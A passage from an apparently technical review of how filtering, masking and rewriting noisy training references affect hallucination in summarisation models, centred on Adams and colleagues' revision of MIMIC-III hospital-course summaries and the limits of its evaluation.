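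The filtered model's best-entailment checkpoint was the most faithful overall, and its lead in the human judgements was statistically significant. People also rated 45% of its summaries good, against 40% for the unfiltered model's equivalent checkpoint. Its summaries were almost the same length, so shorter summaries don't explain the result. Among the best-ROUGE checkpoints, however, people judged the tagged model more faithful than the filtered one.

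Training on the random subset raised the entailment rate from 64% to 70%, most of the gain from filtering at the same kind of checkpoint. A model may become less faithful the longer it trains on noisy references. The unfiltered model reached its best entailment score after 3,600 training steps and its best ROUGE score after 15,000. Any study that compares filtered data with the full dataset, but not with a random subset of equal size, may therefore overstate the benefit of filtering.

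Aharoni and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Filippova's, perhaps because Filippova's filter kept half as large a share of the data and Filippova's model had no pretraining. A pretrained model can already write fluently, so it probably needs fewer examples.

### How the premises hold up

The premise that filtering takes little work holds for name checks, and for loss truncation, which reuses numbers that training produces anyway. Entailment filters take more work to build. For Japanese, Matsumaru and colleagues needed crowd workers to label 12,000 pairs five times each. But a name check also identifies which sentence contains the name missing from the source, so being easy to run is no reason to drop the whole reference. Someone also has to choose a cut-off. Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) point out in *Leveraging Entailment Judgements in Cross-Lingual Summarisation* that no single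 threshold suits every dataset, and they searched for a suitable share of pairs to remove.

Keeping a reference intact avoids errors that cutting can introduce. Filippova warns that cutting unsupported phrases can easily leave a reference ungrammatical. Deleting a whole sentence is safer but can still leave a later pronoun unexplained. If the library summary continued "He also paid for its first books", a name check would keep that sentence because it contains no name, but deleting the sentence about Amos Reed would leave "He" with nobody to refer to. Masking avoids this problem because it leaves the reference complete.

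The premise about alignment is weaker when sources are long. Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini compared several ways of checking 238 reference sentences against Wikipedia articles in other languages. An entailment model given the whole article scored 64.9 on average, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. INFUSE, which first selects the relevant source sentences, scored 77.8. A filter can skip alignment, but it will then judge some references less accurately. Aharoni and colleagues, whose sources were news stories, kept the article whole to avoid losing context.

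How much data a filter loses depends on the length of the references as well as the size of the dataset. If each sentence independently has a 10% chance of being unsupported, a strict filter keeps 90% of one-sentence references, 66% of four-sentence references and 7% of 25-sentence references. Flores and Cohan compared dropping the whole pair with deleting only the sentences that contained an unsupported entity.

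| Dataset | Pairs left: sentences deleted | Pairs left: whole pairs dropped | Outputs with a missing entity: sentences deleted | Outputs with a missing entity: whole pairs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 3,479 (98%) | 245 (7%) | 42.1% | 37.1% |
| MedEasi | 907 (65%) | 857 (61%) | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| ASSET | 18,690 (93%) | 18,229 (91%) | 12.8% | 22.3% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 285,160 (99%) | 187,465 (65%) | 32.0% | 66.7% |
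| XSum | 110,754 (54%) | 110,745 (54%) | 70.0% | 69.3% |

On CNN/DailyMail, dropping whole pairs removed a third of the data and barely improved on ordinary training (68.1%), while deleting sentences more than halved the rate. A shortage of data can't fully explain this, since the remaining 187,465 pairs are still a large training set. On Cochrane, training on the 245 remaining pairs gave a lower rate than training on the 3,479 trimmed pairs, though both had a far lower ROUGE-L than ordinary training. Adams and colleagues argue that filtering works largely because researchers have applied it to large, clean datasets, and they found that it harmed performance on hospital summaries.

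Filtering also changes which kinds of reference remain. In an English-only test, Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini found that removing 40% of the pairs instead of 20% raised the INFUSE faithfulness score from 51.2 to 55.4. Some of that gain probably came from copying, because the share of the summaries' four-word sequences that did not appear in the source fell from 70% to 65%.

The premise about one-sentence references is correct. On XSum, the two methods in the table differ by only nine pairs. So the successful experiments on Gigaword, XSum and XLSum can't show whether dropping the whole text is better, but experiments with longer references can.

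Zhang and Perez-Beltrachini made this comparison by training models to summarise foreign-language Wikipedia articles in English, using references of about three sentences. They trained one model without the pairs whose sentences had the lowest average faithfulness scores (10% of pairs, or 20% for Chinese). For another, they kept every pair but masked the same share of sentences. For French, the INFUSE score was 38.1 with ordinary training, 41.0 after random removal, 46.7 after filtering and 47.5 with masking. For Chinese, filtering barely changed the score (43.9 to 44.1), while masking raised it to 47.9.

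Human judges preferred masking by a wider margin. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the faithfulness of the French-to-English summaries 2.13 with ordinary training, 2.28 with filtering and 2.98 with masking. The ratings for Chinese were 1.90, 2.05 and 2.60. The judges saw only 20 articles per language and often disagreed about faithfulness, but masking also had better INFUSE scores than filtering in three of the four languages.

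## The argument from how errors are spread

How well a filter that drops whole references works depends on how the unsupported sentences are distributed among the references. The filter may work perfectly on one corpus and be useless on another with the same number of unsupported sentences.

### Three ways to spread 2,000 errors

Imagine three corpora, each with 1,000 references of ten sentences. In each corpus, 2,000 sentences are unsupported and 8,000 are supported.

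- In the concentrated corpus, 200 references are unsupported from beginning to end and the other 800 have no errors.
- In the scattered corpus, every reference has exactly two unsupported sentences.
- In the mixed corpus, 200 references have no unsupported sentences, 200 have one, 200 have two, 200 have three and 200 have four.

Suppose a filter drops every reference with more than k unsupported sentences. The table shows how many unsupported sentences stay in the training data and how many supported ones the filter throws away.

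| k | Concentrated: unsupported left / supported lost | Scattered: unsupported left / supported lost | Mixed: unsupported left / supported lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 8,000 | 0 / 6,000 |
| 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 8,000 | 200 / 4,200 |
| 2 | 0 / 0 | 2,000 / 0 | 600 / 2,600 |
| 3 | 0 / 0 | 2,000 / 0 | 1,200 / 1,200 |
| 4 | 0 / 0 | 2,000 / 0 | 2,000 / 0 |

In the concentrated corpus, any k from 0 to 9 makes the filter remove every error and keep every supported sentence. In the scattered corpus, the filter keeps everything or nothing. In the mixed corpus, it removes nothing when k is 4. Every lower setting removes some errors, but each step down discards more supported sentences per error. Lowering k from 4 to 3 removes 1.5 supported sentences for each unsupported one, and lowering it from 1 to 0 removes nine. Deleting or masking single sentences would remove all 2,000 errors and keep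 all 8,000 supported sentences in every corpus, if the sentence labels were right.

A team can tell which kind of corpus it has from a histogram of the hallucination rate for each reference, but not from the average rate, which is 20% of sentences in all three. The concentrated corpus would have one bar at 0% and another at 100%, the scattered corpus a single bar at 20%, and the mixed corpus five equal bars from 0% to 40%.

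### The spread of errors in hospital records

An appendix to *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* describes histograms of this kind for MIMIC-III, a public database of records from intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. Adams and colleagues counted entities instead of sentences. The rates for whole references were spread fairly evenly, with no clear boundary between good references and bad ones. The rates for single sentences were also spread fairly evenly, though less so. Fewer than 2,000 references had no unsupported entity.

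The paper classifies 417,318 reference sentences as supported and 595,300 as unsupported. At an average of 23.5 sentences per reference, that implies about 43,000 references. This estimate is about a tenth too low, because Adams gives the exact split as 45,168 for training, 1,195 for validation and 1,190 for testing, or 47,553 in total. With either total, fewer than one reference in twenty was free of unsupported entities.

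According to a footnote, the sentence histogram covers only sentences with several entities. It leaves out the 14% of sentences with no entities and the 30% with exactly one. A sentence with one entity can only have a rate of 0% or 100%, and the average for these sentences is 41%, so about 41% of them are at 100% and the rest are at 0%. Including them would make the histogram less even by adding sentences at both ends.

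A fairly even histogram means that errors are spread unevenly, with references differing in quality much more than they would by chance. An average reference has about 50 entity mentions, 40% of which are missing from the notes. If every mention had the same independent 40% chance of being unsupported, about 95% of references would have between 26% and 54% of their mentions unsupported, and the histogram would have a hump in the middle. The hospital data therefore resemble the mixed corpus more than the scattered one, and a filter can use the differences in quality between references.

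Errors are probably widespread because nearly every patient's source is incomplete. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, note that MIMIC-III contains intensive-care notes and radiology and cardiology reports, but no notes from other wards or outpatient clinics. The doctors who wrote the summaries could read those notes. *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?* lists other sources of content missing from inpatient records, such as referral documents and emergency room records. However, Adams and colleagues found no correlation between a reference's hallucination rate and how many days the patient had spent outside intensive care, which is surprising if missing ward notes are the main cause. Well-supported references did tend to have more source notes and more types of note.

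### The argument in steps

Adams and colleagues concluded from the histograms that they should address quality by the sentence instead of by the reference. With the premises that they state elsewhere in the paper, the argument runs as follows:

1. Unsupported content is not concentrated in a small group of references.
2. No threshold on the hallucination rate separates good references from bad ones.
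3. Few references are completely clean.
4. The references that a filter would discard contain many supported sentences.
5. Training data are scarce, so losing those sentences does harm.
6. It is therefore better to find and repair the unsupported sentences than to drop whole references.

Adams makes the case more strongly in the thesis, writing that almost every reference has some unsupported content and that filtering would be "too draconian". Each premise can be disputed.

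### Errors in the entity matching

The histograms depend on a program that decides whether an entity in the reference matches one in the notes. It accepts a match if the two mentions share enough medical codes, are similar enough in wording, or have a high enough average over several measures. The code measure is

overlap = |c₁ ∩ c₂| / (|c₁| + |c₂|)

where c₁ and c₂ are the sets of codes for the two mentions. Identical sets score 0.5, so the threshold of 0.4 requires the codes to be nearly the same. Tests, procedures and treatments, which make up 34% of the entity mentions in references, have no codes, and the program matches them by wording alone. Adams and colleagues checked the thresholds on a set of pairs labelled by hand, but Adams acknowledges that nobody confirmed the level of unsupported content with a large human study, and that shallow measures of overlap may explain some of it.

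Hegselmann and colleagues obtained very poor results with a similar method. Only 7.4% of the entities it flagged in doctors' instructions to patients matched an error that their annotators had marked, and it found only 16.4% of the marked errors. Adding a measure of similarity, so that synonyms could match, raised the share of flags that matched to just 8.0%. This was a harder test, because the instructions translate medical terms into everyday language and the annotators accepted general medical advice that the source lacked. The figures therefore don't carry over to the hospital-course data, but they are a reason for caution.

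Matching errors could make the histogram look more even than it should. If the program wrongly flags a share a of supported entities and misses a share b of unsupported ones, a reference with a true rate r will have an expected measured rate of

r(1 − b) + (1 − r)a

Suppose half the references have a true rate of 0% and the other half 80%, and a is 10% and b is 20%. The measured rates will then cluster around 10% and 66%. These clusters are closer together than the true rates, but with 50 entities per reference they would still be easy to tell apart. The matching errors would fill the gap only if they varied a great deal from one reference to another, perhaps because some doctors abbreviate much more than others.

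The count of clean references is more sensitive to the program's mistakes. If the program wrongly flagged 5% of supported entities, independently, a fully supported reference with 50 entities would have only an 8% chance of appearing clean. The true number of clean references could then be several times the reported number. They would probably still be a small minority, because most of them would have at most 10% of their entities flagged. Only about 6,000 of the 45,000 training references passed a filter that required this and also required at least 75% of the reference's words to appear in the notes.

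Entity matching also misses errors. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a summary can add an unsupported cause to an event even when every named entity is correct. In an example from Chung and colleagues, a model-written summary stated that a patient was put on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes, the reason was a procedure. A program that looked for the entities would probably find them all in the record. Some references that appear clean may therefore contain such errors.

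Human checks suggest that faulty matching doesn't account for all the unsupported content. Chung and colleagues had three doctors judge each statement from 100 doctor-written summaries in the same database, and found many that the notes could not support. The exact shape of the histogram remains uncertain.

### Filtering without a natural cut-off

A filter can help even if its threshold is arbitrary, as it does in the mixed corpus. Adams and colleagues tested this by training Longformer and BART on differently treated versions of the hospital data. They tried the strict filter just described, a filter that kept only the references whose source included an admission note, loss truncation, Filippova's quality tags, and masking of the unsupported entities. In the table, coverage is the share of the reference's supported entities that the generated summary includes.

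| Training data | Longformer: unsupported entities | BART: unsupported entities | Longformer: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 36.8% | 38.9% | 48.2% |
| Strict filter | 18.4% | 22.9% | 46.9% |
| Admission-note filter | 20.1% | 25.6% | 41.2% |
| Loss truncation | 36.3% | 40.9% | 47.4% |
| Quality tags | 36.5% | 40.3% | 49.0% |
| Unsupported entities masked | 33.8% | 37.6% | 47.7% |

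The strict filter discarded 87% of the training references and still halved Longformer's rate of unsupported entities, with little loss of coverage. These results are more mixed than the claim in the paper's abstract that filtering is detrimental to performance on smaller or noisier corpora. A clinician rated summaries for ten patients on a scale from 1 to 5. The filtered model scored 3.2 for consistency with the notes, compared with 1.5 for the model trained on the original references, but it scored lower for fluency, at 3.3 compared with 3.9. Adams and colleagues did not train a model on a random sample of 6,000 references for comparison, so some of the gain may come from using less data.

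The admission-note filter is also evidence against the claim that no boundary separates good references from bad ones. It checks whether the source contains an admission note and doesn't examine the reference, yet the 5,700 references it kept had 91.5% of their entities supported on average, compared with 60.4% for the full training set. These figures imply an average of about 56% for the discarded references. The filter therefore identified a group of much better references, even though the histogram of hallucination rates had no obvious gap.

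Masking is the only method in the table that acts on a unit smaller than the reference, and it barely helped. Adams and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of assigning credit to single tokens when noise is so widespread. Another possible reason is that masking an entity leaves the words around it. One reference describes a patient who was given two cough medicines that the notes don't mention. If their names were masked, the model would still learn to write that the patient was given something for a cough, and would have to supply a name in its own summary. Masking the whole sentence would avoid this, but Adams and colleagues didn't test it. Rewriting the unsupported sentences lowered the rate of unsupported entities far more than either filter did. The recommendation to work by the sentence therefore has experimental support that the histograms alone don't provide.

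### Good sentences in bad references

The premise that a filter discards good sentences holds up well. The 6,000 references that passed the strict filter contain roughly 145,000 sentences. Even if all of them were supported, the discarded references would still contain at least 270,000 of the corpus's 417,318 supported sentences, or about two thirds. By the same reasoning, the filter removes at least 450,000 unsupported sentences. The discarded supported sentences could be useful for training if a method could separate them from the unsupported ones.

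Separating supported sentences from unsupported ones is difficult because many sentences are partly supported. Adams and colleagues classify a sentence as supported only if it has no unsupported entity and is similar enough in meaning to the source sentences aligned with it. Of the unsupported sentences, 47% fail both tests, 38% are similar enough but have an unsupported entity, and 15% have no unsupported entity but are not similar enough. One sentence in the 38% group reports that a patient's chest tube "was removed without complications". The notes confirm the removal but don't mention complications. Deleting this sentence would lose a supported fact, just as dropping a reference loses supported sentences.

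The argument against scoring whole references therefore also applies, with less force, to giving each sentence a yes-or-no label. If error rates were spread evenly among sentences, the same argument would be a reason to score claims or entities instead. Chung and colleagues add that it is unclear what annotators should do when they must give a partly supported sentence a single label. When doctors judged doctor-written summaries, they agreed on 66.6% of sentences and 73.3% of single claims. Of the sentences, 19.8% were fragments, instructions, questions or statements too vague to be true or false, compared with 0.4% of the claims that a language model had extracted.

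But extraction introduces its own errors. One sentence listed several tests and several negative findings, and the model extracted from it the claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which such a scan could not detect.

Partly supported sentences can also be given a middle grade. *CARE* (2026) labels a hospital-course statement "partial" if the record supports its main claim but a clinically relevant detail is imprecise or incomplete. Chung and colleagues instead group partly supported statements with contradictions. A sentence with one imprecise detail could therefore count as an error under their rule but as "partial" under the rule in *CARE*, and the choice of rule would change the histogram for a corpus.

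### How scarce the data are

Whether 6,000 references are too few depends on the model. Hegselmann and colleagues reduced hallucinations in Llama 2 by training it on 100 hand-cleaned texts, which suggests that a large pretrained model needs far fewer. In their study, two annotators also rated summaries for 20 patients. The median consistency rating was 4 out of 5 for a version of Llama 2 trained on 100 cleaned and polished examples, and 3 for a Longformer model trained on 20,942 uncleaned ones. The models differ in size as well as in training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cleaning. The patient instructions in the study are also shorter than hospital-course summaries, and a model may need more examples to learn the longer form. Still, the premise that data are scarce is weaker now than it was for the smaller models of 2022, and even the few clean references in MIMIC-III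 outnumber the 100 cleaned examples used to train Llama 2.

Filtering also makes the patients in the training set less representative, however much data there is. References that pass the filter are longer and more detailed, and come from patients whose care is better documented in the available notes. References average 50 entities in the original training set, 55 after the strict filter and 64 after the admission-note filter. A model trained on the filtered references may do worse on patients with sparse records. A sentence-level method can keep every patient in the training set, although it will retain less text for those with poor documentation.

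### Where the argument applies

The argument is strongest for a corpus with long references, errors in nearly all of them and no large group of clean examples. A filter on such a corpus must either keep many errors or discard much supported text. Sentence labels offer a way to avoid that choice, but they don't guarantee a more faithful model, as the weak result for masking entities shows.

The argument fails when the references are one sentence long, as in XSum. It is also weak when many references are already clean. *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023) reports a manual check of 50 references that describe charts, 20 of which contained information that the chart did not support. An accurate filter could keep the other 30, and losing 40% of a large corpus might do little harm. The argument is similarly weak for news corpora from which a filter removes few pairs. A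 filter can also work well when errors have a cause that is easy to detect, such as a missing document or a reference paired with the wrong source.

A team can find out which kind of corpus it has by labelling each sentence in a random sample of references as supported or unsupported, then plotting the share of unsupported sentences in each reference. This requires sentence-level judgements even if the team then decides to filter whole references.

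## Rewriting unsupported sentences in hospital summaries

In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, Adams and colleagues used sentence labels to rebuild their hospital dataset. They kept the supported sentences unchanged and trained a model, the reviser, to rewrite the rest using the patients' notes. The rebuilt training set has as many references as the original, but the reviser wrote about 59% of the sentences in it.

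### Finding the evidence for each sentence

For an average hospital stay, the alignment procedure has to search 703 sentences from 29 notes. Only 46% of the words in a reference are copied from the notes, so a program can't find the evidence for a sentence just by searching for the same words. Adams and colleagues instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token from its context. Words with similar meanings, such as "fever" and "febrile", should have similar embeddings. The match between token k of a reference sentence and a source sentence s is the highest cosine similarity between k and any token ℓ in s:

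a(k, s) = max over ℓ of cos(h(k), h(ℓ))

where h gives the embedding of a token. The alignment procedure picks the source sentence with the highest weighted average match,

score(s) = Σₖ wₖ a(k, s) / Σₖ wₖ

Every weight wₖ starts at 1. After the procedure picks a sentence s*, it lowers each weight to 1 − a(k, s*), unless the weight is already lower, and then picks again.

Suppose a reference sentence has two tokens, "fever" and "antibiotics", and the notes contain three candidate sentences.

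| Source sentence | Match with "fever" | Match with "antibiotics" | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | already picked |
| B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.37 |

The procedure picks A first, and the weights then fall to 0.1 for "fever" and 0.7 for "antibiotics". Sentence C scored second highest in round 1, but it mostly repeats A, so B now scores higher. Avoiding repetition matters in hospital records because staff often copy text from one note into the next. The procedure discards any of its five picks that improve the match too little.

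### Deciding which sentences to rewrite

Adams and colleagues count a reference sentence as supported if it has no unsupported entity and is similar enough in meaning to its aligned evidence. They measure similarity by BERTScore precision, the average similarity between each token in the sentence and its best match in the evidence, with a threshold of 0.75. About 41% of the sentences pass both tests, and the reviser rewrites the rest.

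Each test catches errors that the other misses. The sentence about a chest tube removed "without complications" has a BERTScore precision of 0.88 and fails only the entity test. Another reference reports that social workers followed a patient after a stillbirth. Both of its entities match the notes, but its precision is only 0.70 because the evidence doesn't mention social work.

A sentence can pass both tests and still contain unsupported details. In the paper's example of a supported sentence, a patient was started on heparin for a clot in the heart, and doctors placed a pacing wire while the patient was still in the catheterisation laboratory. The aligned passages mention the clot, the heparin and the wire, but not the laboratory or the order of events. The reviser learns from the sentences that passed, so it probably learns to accept some unsupported details.

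### Making errors on purpose

Training a reviser normally requires pairs of unsupported sentences and correct rewrites, but nobody had written any. The team instead created the pairs by damaging supported sentences.

ReDRESS, the model that corrupts sentences, is initialized from BART. For each sentence, a program finds similar sentences in other discharge summaries and collects 25 medical terms from them. During training, the program deletes a stretch of the sentence and swaps about half of the sentence's entities for terms from the list. It then adds the entities it removed to the list. ReDRESS learns to restore the original sentence from the corrupted version, the number of swaps and the updated list.

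Once ReDRESS has learned to recover original sentences, two changes make it produce errors. The program leaves the original entities off the list and overstates the number of swaps by one. ReDRESS can then no longer recover the original sentence, so it writes a fluent one with plausible but wrong terms. About 38% of the entities in these sentences are unsupported, close to the 40% in real references. The share falls to 28% with the correct number of swaps and to 27% with the original entities left on the list.

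### Training the reviser

The reviser is another model based on BART. It takes a draft sentence and some evidence from the notes and writes a new sentence. It was trained on four kinds of examples.

| Draft | Evidence | Output | What the reviser learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A damaged sentence | The evidence for the original sentence | The original sentence | To write this |
| A different sentence from the same reference | The evidence for the original sentence | The original sentence | To write this |
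| A damaged sentence | The evidence for the original sentence | A damaged version | To avoid this |
| The original sentence | The evidence for a different sentence | The original sentence, unchanged | To avoid this |

With y for the output, d for the draft and S for the evidence, the training loss is

loss = − (average of log p(y | d, S) over outputs to write) − (average of log(1 − p(y | d, S)) over outputs to avoid)

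The loss falls as the model gives higher probability to the outputs it should write and lower probability to those it should avoid. (The formula printed in the paper has one sign reversed, but the text describes this loss.) This is a form of contrastive learning, in which a model learns from good and bad examples together.

The reviser learns to ignore the draft and summarise the evidence when a reference has almost nothing in common with the notes. It learns this from the examples that have a different sentence as the draft.

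### Choosing among ten rewrites

Adams and colleagues noticed that the reviser made too many changes to sentences that were mostly supported and too few to sentences that were badly unsupported. They therefore added two control codes to its input, one for the share of the output's words that should come from the draft and one for the share that should come from the evidence. For a real unsupported sentence, the program sets the draft code to the share of the draft's words that appear in the evidence. It then varies the evidence code to get ten candidates, which range from loose paraphrases to near copies of the notes.

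A scoring rule picks one of the ten candidates to replace the original sentence, even if the candidate would fail the support test. The paper tests two rules. The first picks the candidate with the highest BERTScore precision, which favours wording close to the notes ("close rewrites" below). The second also penalises long copied passages ("free rewrites"). As a simple baseline, the paper replaces each unsupported sentence with the most similar source sentence, without using the reviser.

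The paper illustrates the method with the reference about cough medicine. The doctor had written that a woman was coughing frequently and received Robitussin DM and Robitussin with codeine, but the notes record only an occasional cough. According to the notes, emergency staff put her on BiPAP, a machine that helps a patient breathe through a mask, but took her off it before transferring her, and she then spent the night on oxygen from a nasal tube. The reviser removed both medicines, kept the cough and added that she "was on BiPAP" when she arrived on the floor.

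The paper labels this rewrite "supported", but the notes contradict it, because the woman had come off BiPAP before she arrived. The reviser therefore replaced an extrinsic hallucination with an intrinsic one, which the entity test can't detect because every entity in the rewrite appears in the notes.

### Results

Adams and colleagues trained summarisers on each version of the data and tested them all on the same 1,190 hospital stays. The table gives the results for Longformer. "Entailed" is the share of generated sentences that a medical entailment model classified as following from the notes. Coverage is defined as before.

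| Training data | Training references | Entities per training reference | Unsupported entities in output | Entailed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 45,000 | 50 | 36.8% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| Admission-note filter | 5,700 | 64 | 20.1% | 61.6% | 41.2% |
| Strict filter | 6,000 | 55 | 18.4% | 61.6% | 46.9% |
| Unsupported entities masked | 45,000 | 50 | 33.8% | 55.0% | 47.7% |
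| Copied source sentences | 45,000 | 28 | 5.4% | 78.6% | 52.4% |
| Close rewrites | 45,000 | 29 | 3.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Free rewrites | 45,000 | 26 | 5.6% | 76.3% | 57.1% |

The models trained on rewritten references did best on all three measures of output. BART showed the same pattern. After training on copied or rewritten sentences, 7.3% to 9.1% of its entities were unsupported, compared with 38.9% after training on the original references. Coverage rose even though the new references contain about half as many entities, probably because the summariser no longer learns to write about things that aren't in the notes.

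As the weak result for masking shows, using a smaller unit did not by itself make the summaries much more faithful.

The clinician who rated summaries from the original and filtered models also rated summaries from the model trained on free rewrites. Rating all 30 summaries, three for each of the ten patients, took four days.

| | Original references | Strict filter | Free rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
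| Consistency with the notes | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Relevance | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Fluency | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Coherence | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Filtering alone accounts for 1.7 points of the 2.0-point improvement in consistency. By the automatic measure, the filtered model had more than three times as many unsupported entities as the model trained on free rewrites (18.4% against 5.6%), but the clinician rated it only 0.3 points lower. The consistency ratings for each system had a standard deviation of about 1.04, so if they are independent, the difference between two averages of ten ratings has a standard error of about 0.5. The 0.3-point difference could easily be chance, though the 1.7-point improvement probably isn't. The abstract's claim that rewriting produces "much more faithful" models than filtering therefore depends on the automatic scores.

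The lower coherence rating for free rewrites could also be chance, because coherence ratings varied more (a standard deviation of 1.34) and the model had the most coherent summary for three of the ten patients. But a plausible cause is that the reviser works on one sentence at a time, without access to the rest of the reference, so it can't account for what a reader already knows. One summary with a low coherence rating opens with scan findings instead of the reason for admission, and later reports "no further episodes of bradycardia" (a slow heartbeat) without having mentioned any earlier ones.

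### Separating the labels from the rewriting

The improvement could come from knowing which sentences are bad, from the new text that replaces them, or from both. The baseline with copied source sentences helps separate these explanations because it uses the same sentence labels but no reviser. It reduced unsupported entities from 36.8% to 5.4%, nearly as much as the best rewrites. The deliberate errors, contrastive training and control codes therefore add little on this measure.

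The reviser mainly improves coverage and makes the style more suitable. The model trained on copied sentences produced summaries with note headings such as "Transfer note" and long lists of measurements. Free rewrites gave a narrative closer to what doctors write.

In the paper's tests with free rewrites, removing parts of the method one at a time lowered the share of generated sentences that were entailed from 76.3%. The share was 72.1% without the damaged sentences from ReDRESS, 73.8% without the mismatched drafts and evidence, and 72.4% without any outputs to avoid. Without the control codes, the reviser produced one rewrite per sentence instead of ten, and the share fell to 62.5%, barely above the strict filter's 61.6%. Much of the advantage over filtering therefore comes from generating many candidates and choosing the best.

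Adams and colleagues did not test the simplest use of the labels, deleting every unsupported sentence and training on what remains. At the average rate of support, a reference of average length (23.5 sentences) would keep nine or ten sentences. This method would not require a reviser, and the data would still cover most of the 45,000 hospital stays.

Average entity counts suggest that deleting unsupported sentences might work fairly well. An original reference has about 30 supported entities and 20 unsupported ones. It has about 28 supported and fewer than one unsupported after close rewriting, and about 25 supported and one unsupported after free rewriting. Rewriting therefore removes unsupported entities without increasing the average number of supported ones. But deletion would also lose the supported parts of many sentences and could leave gaps in the story. Flores and Cohan's success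 with deletion on CNN/DailyMail is encouraging, though news references are much shorter and have fewer errors.

Hegselmann and colleagues ran the closest test on hospital text, in which annotators removed or replaced unsupported spans by hand. Their experiment doesn't separate the effects of removal and replacement either, but it shows which errors became rarer. Across 20 summaries, Llama 2 invented 16 medical conditions after training on the original texts and seven after training on the cleaned ones. The number of contradictions of the source hardly changed (three and four), and neither did the number of unsupported general words, such as "mild" (11 and 10). These counts are small, but they suggest that cleaning references may reduce invented facts more than misused ones.

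The 2022 paper also doesn't test rewriting every sentence, whatever its label. If that worked equally well, the labels would be useful mainly for preserving the doctor's own words where possible. Nor does the paper test training on only 6,000 rewritten references, so its comparison with the strict filter can't separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of having more than seven times as many references.

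### How independent the scores are

The entity matcher that labels the training sentences also grades the finished summaries. If it fails to match an abbreviation in the references to a term in the notes that means the same thing, it will label sentences containing that abbreviation as unsupported, and the reviser will replace them with wording from the notes. The summariser will then learn to avoid the abbreviation, and its hallucination rate will fall even though its summaries are no more faithful. The method relies even more on BERTScore, using it to find the evidence, label the sentences and choose among the rewrites, and the paper also reports it as a result.

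The entailment model was not used to build the data, so the rise in entailment from 48.4% to between 76.3% and 83.7% is stronger evidence. But an entailment model may also favour text that stays close to the source. *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2023) compared automatic scores with clinicians' judgements of 245 summary sentences. A general-purpose entailment metric correlated with the judgements at 0.453, and the share of words copied from the notes correlated at 0.457. Rewriting makes references more like the notes, so some of the improvement in entailment could reflect copying.

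The same study suggests that counting entities absent from the notes misses most errors. Six clinicians checked summaries for 29 hospital stays, written by a Longformer model trained on unrevised references from a different hospital. They found a mistake in 18% of the medical terms and actions that the summaries mentioned:

- 11% were in the notes, but the summary gave incorrect details about them.
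- 4% were not in the notes.
- 3% were in the notes, but the summary left out important details about them.

About four fifths of the mistakes concerned things the notes mentioned. The clinicians judged 57% of the incorrect details critical, meaning they could harm the patient's present or future treatment.

A sentence copied from an earlier note agrees with that note, but it may give a false picture of the whole stay if the patient's condition later changed. One summary repeated "Rest - as per assessment" word for word from an earlier note, but the patient was gravely ill by the time of discharge. This is a problem for the baseline that uses copied source sentences, which the 2022 paper describes as "perfectly faithful".

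Nobody has sorted the errors of a model trained on rewritten references into these categories. Doing so would be useful because a summariser trained on many sentences like the BiPAP rewrite could invent fewer things but misreport more of what is in the notes.

### Whether a rewritten reference keeps the doctor's meaning

The woman with the cough may well have received both medicines. Chung and colleagues point out that doctors writing these summaries could also draw on discussions with the patient and the care team. If the doctor was right, the rewrite removed a true statement and added a false one. It also shifted the sentence's focus from relieving a cough to, mainly, how the patient was breathing when she arrived.

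Parts of the method encourage such changes. The draft code signals the reviser to drop words that the evidence lacks, and training examples with mismatched drafts teach it to ignore a draft entirely when it is unrelated to the evidence. An unsupported statement can still show what the doctor thought important, but after rewriting, the choice of content depends partly on which source sentences the alignment procedure found.

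Models trained on rewritten references included more of the supported entities from the doctors' original summaries. This rise in coverage is some reassurance that models can still learn what belongs in a summary after the references are rewritten. But coverage only counts entities, so it can miss errors in the statements about them. The clinician in the study rated generated summaries and did not compare rewritten references with the originals, so the study has no direct measure of how often rewriting changed the meaning.

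Whether a change of meaning matters depends on how the rewritten reference is used. It can be a good training target even if it leaves out something true, because a summariser shouldn't state what it can't find in the notes. But it would be a poor record of the patient's care, and anyone who used it to check whether other summaries were complete would miss whatever the reviser had removed.

Sometimes a better remedy is to extend the source. Adams lists several reasons why a hospital reference may contain facts that the notes lack, including incomplete extraction of notes from the record system and information stored only in structured tables. An order for cough medicine could be in such a table. Adding it to the source would support the doctor's sentence as written, just as using the full article instead of its first sentence supported most of the Gigaword headlines. Extending the source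 can't help with facts that nobody recorded.

In the thesis, Adams calls reference revision complex and "imperfect", because a summariser trained on rewritten text can be only as informative, coherent and faithful as the reviser. Adams also expects large language models to need only a limited number of high-quality references written by people. Hegselmann and colleagues' results with 100 hand-cleaned texts are consistent with this. Their two annotators each spent 36 hours labelling, including six hours settling disagreements. But a person editing by hand can remove an unsupported phrase such as "without complications" and leave the rest of the sentence as the doctor wrote it.

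The reviser can also correct a summariser's output, leaving the references unchanged. Adams and colleagues tried this on summaries from the model trained on the original references, giving the reviser each generated sentence with its aligned evidence. They compared sentences with similar amounts of copying, so that the reviser couldn't score higher just by copying more. The corrected sentences were entailed more often than the uncorrected ones, especially when the entailment model chose the best of several candidates. Because the same model also scored the results, part of that last gain is expected from the selection alone.

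## Sentence labels and whole-response rewards in training language models

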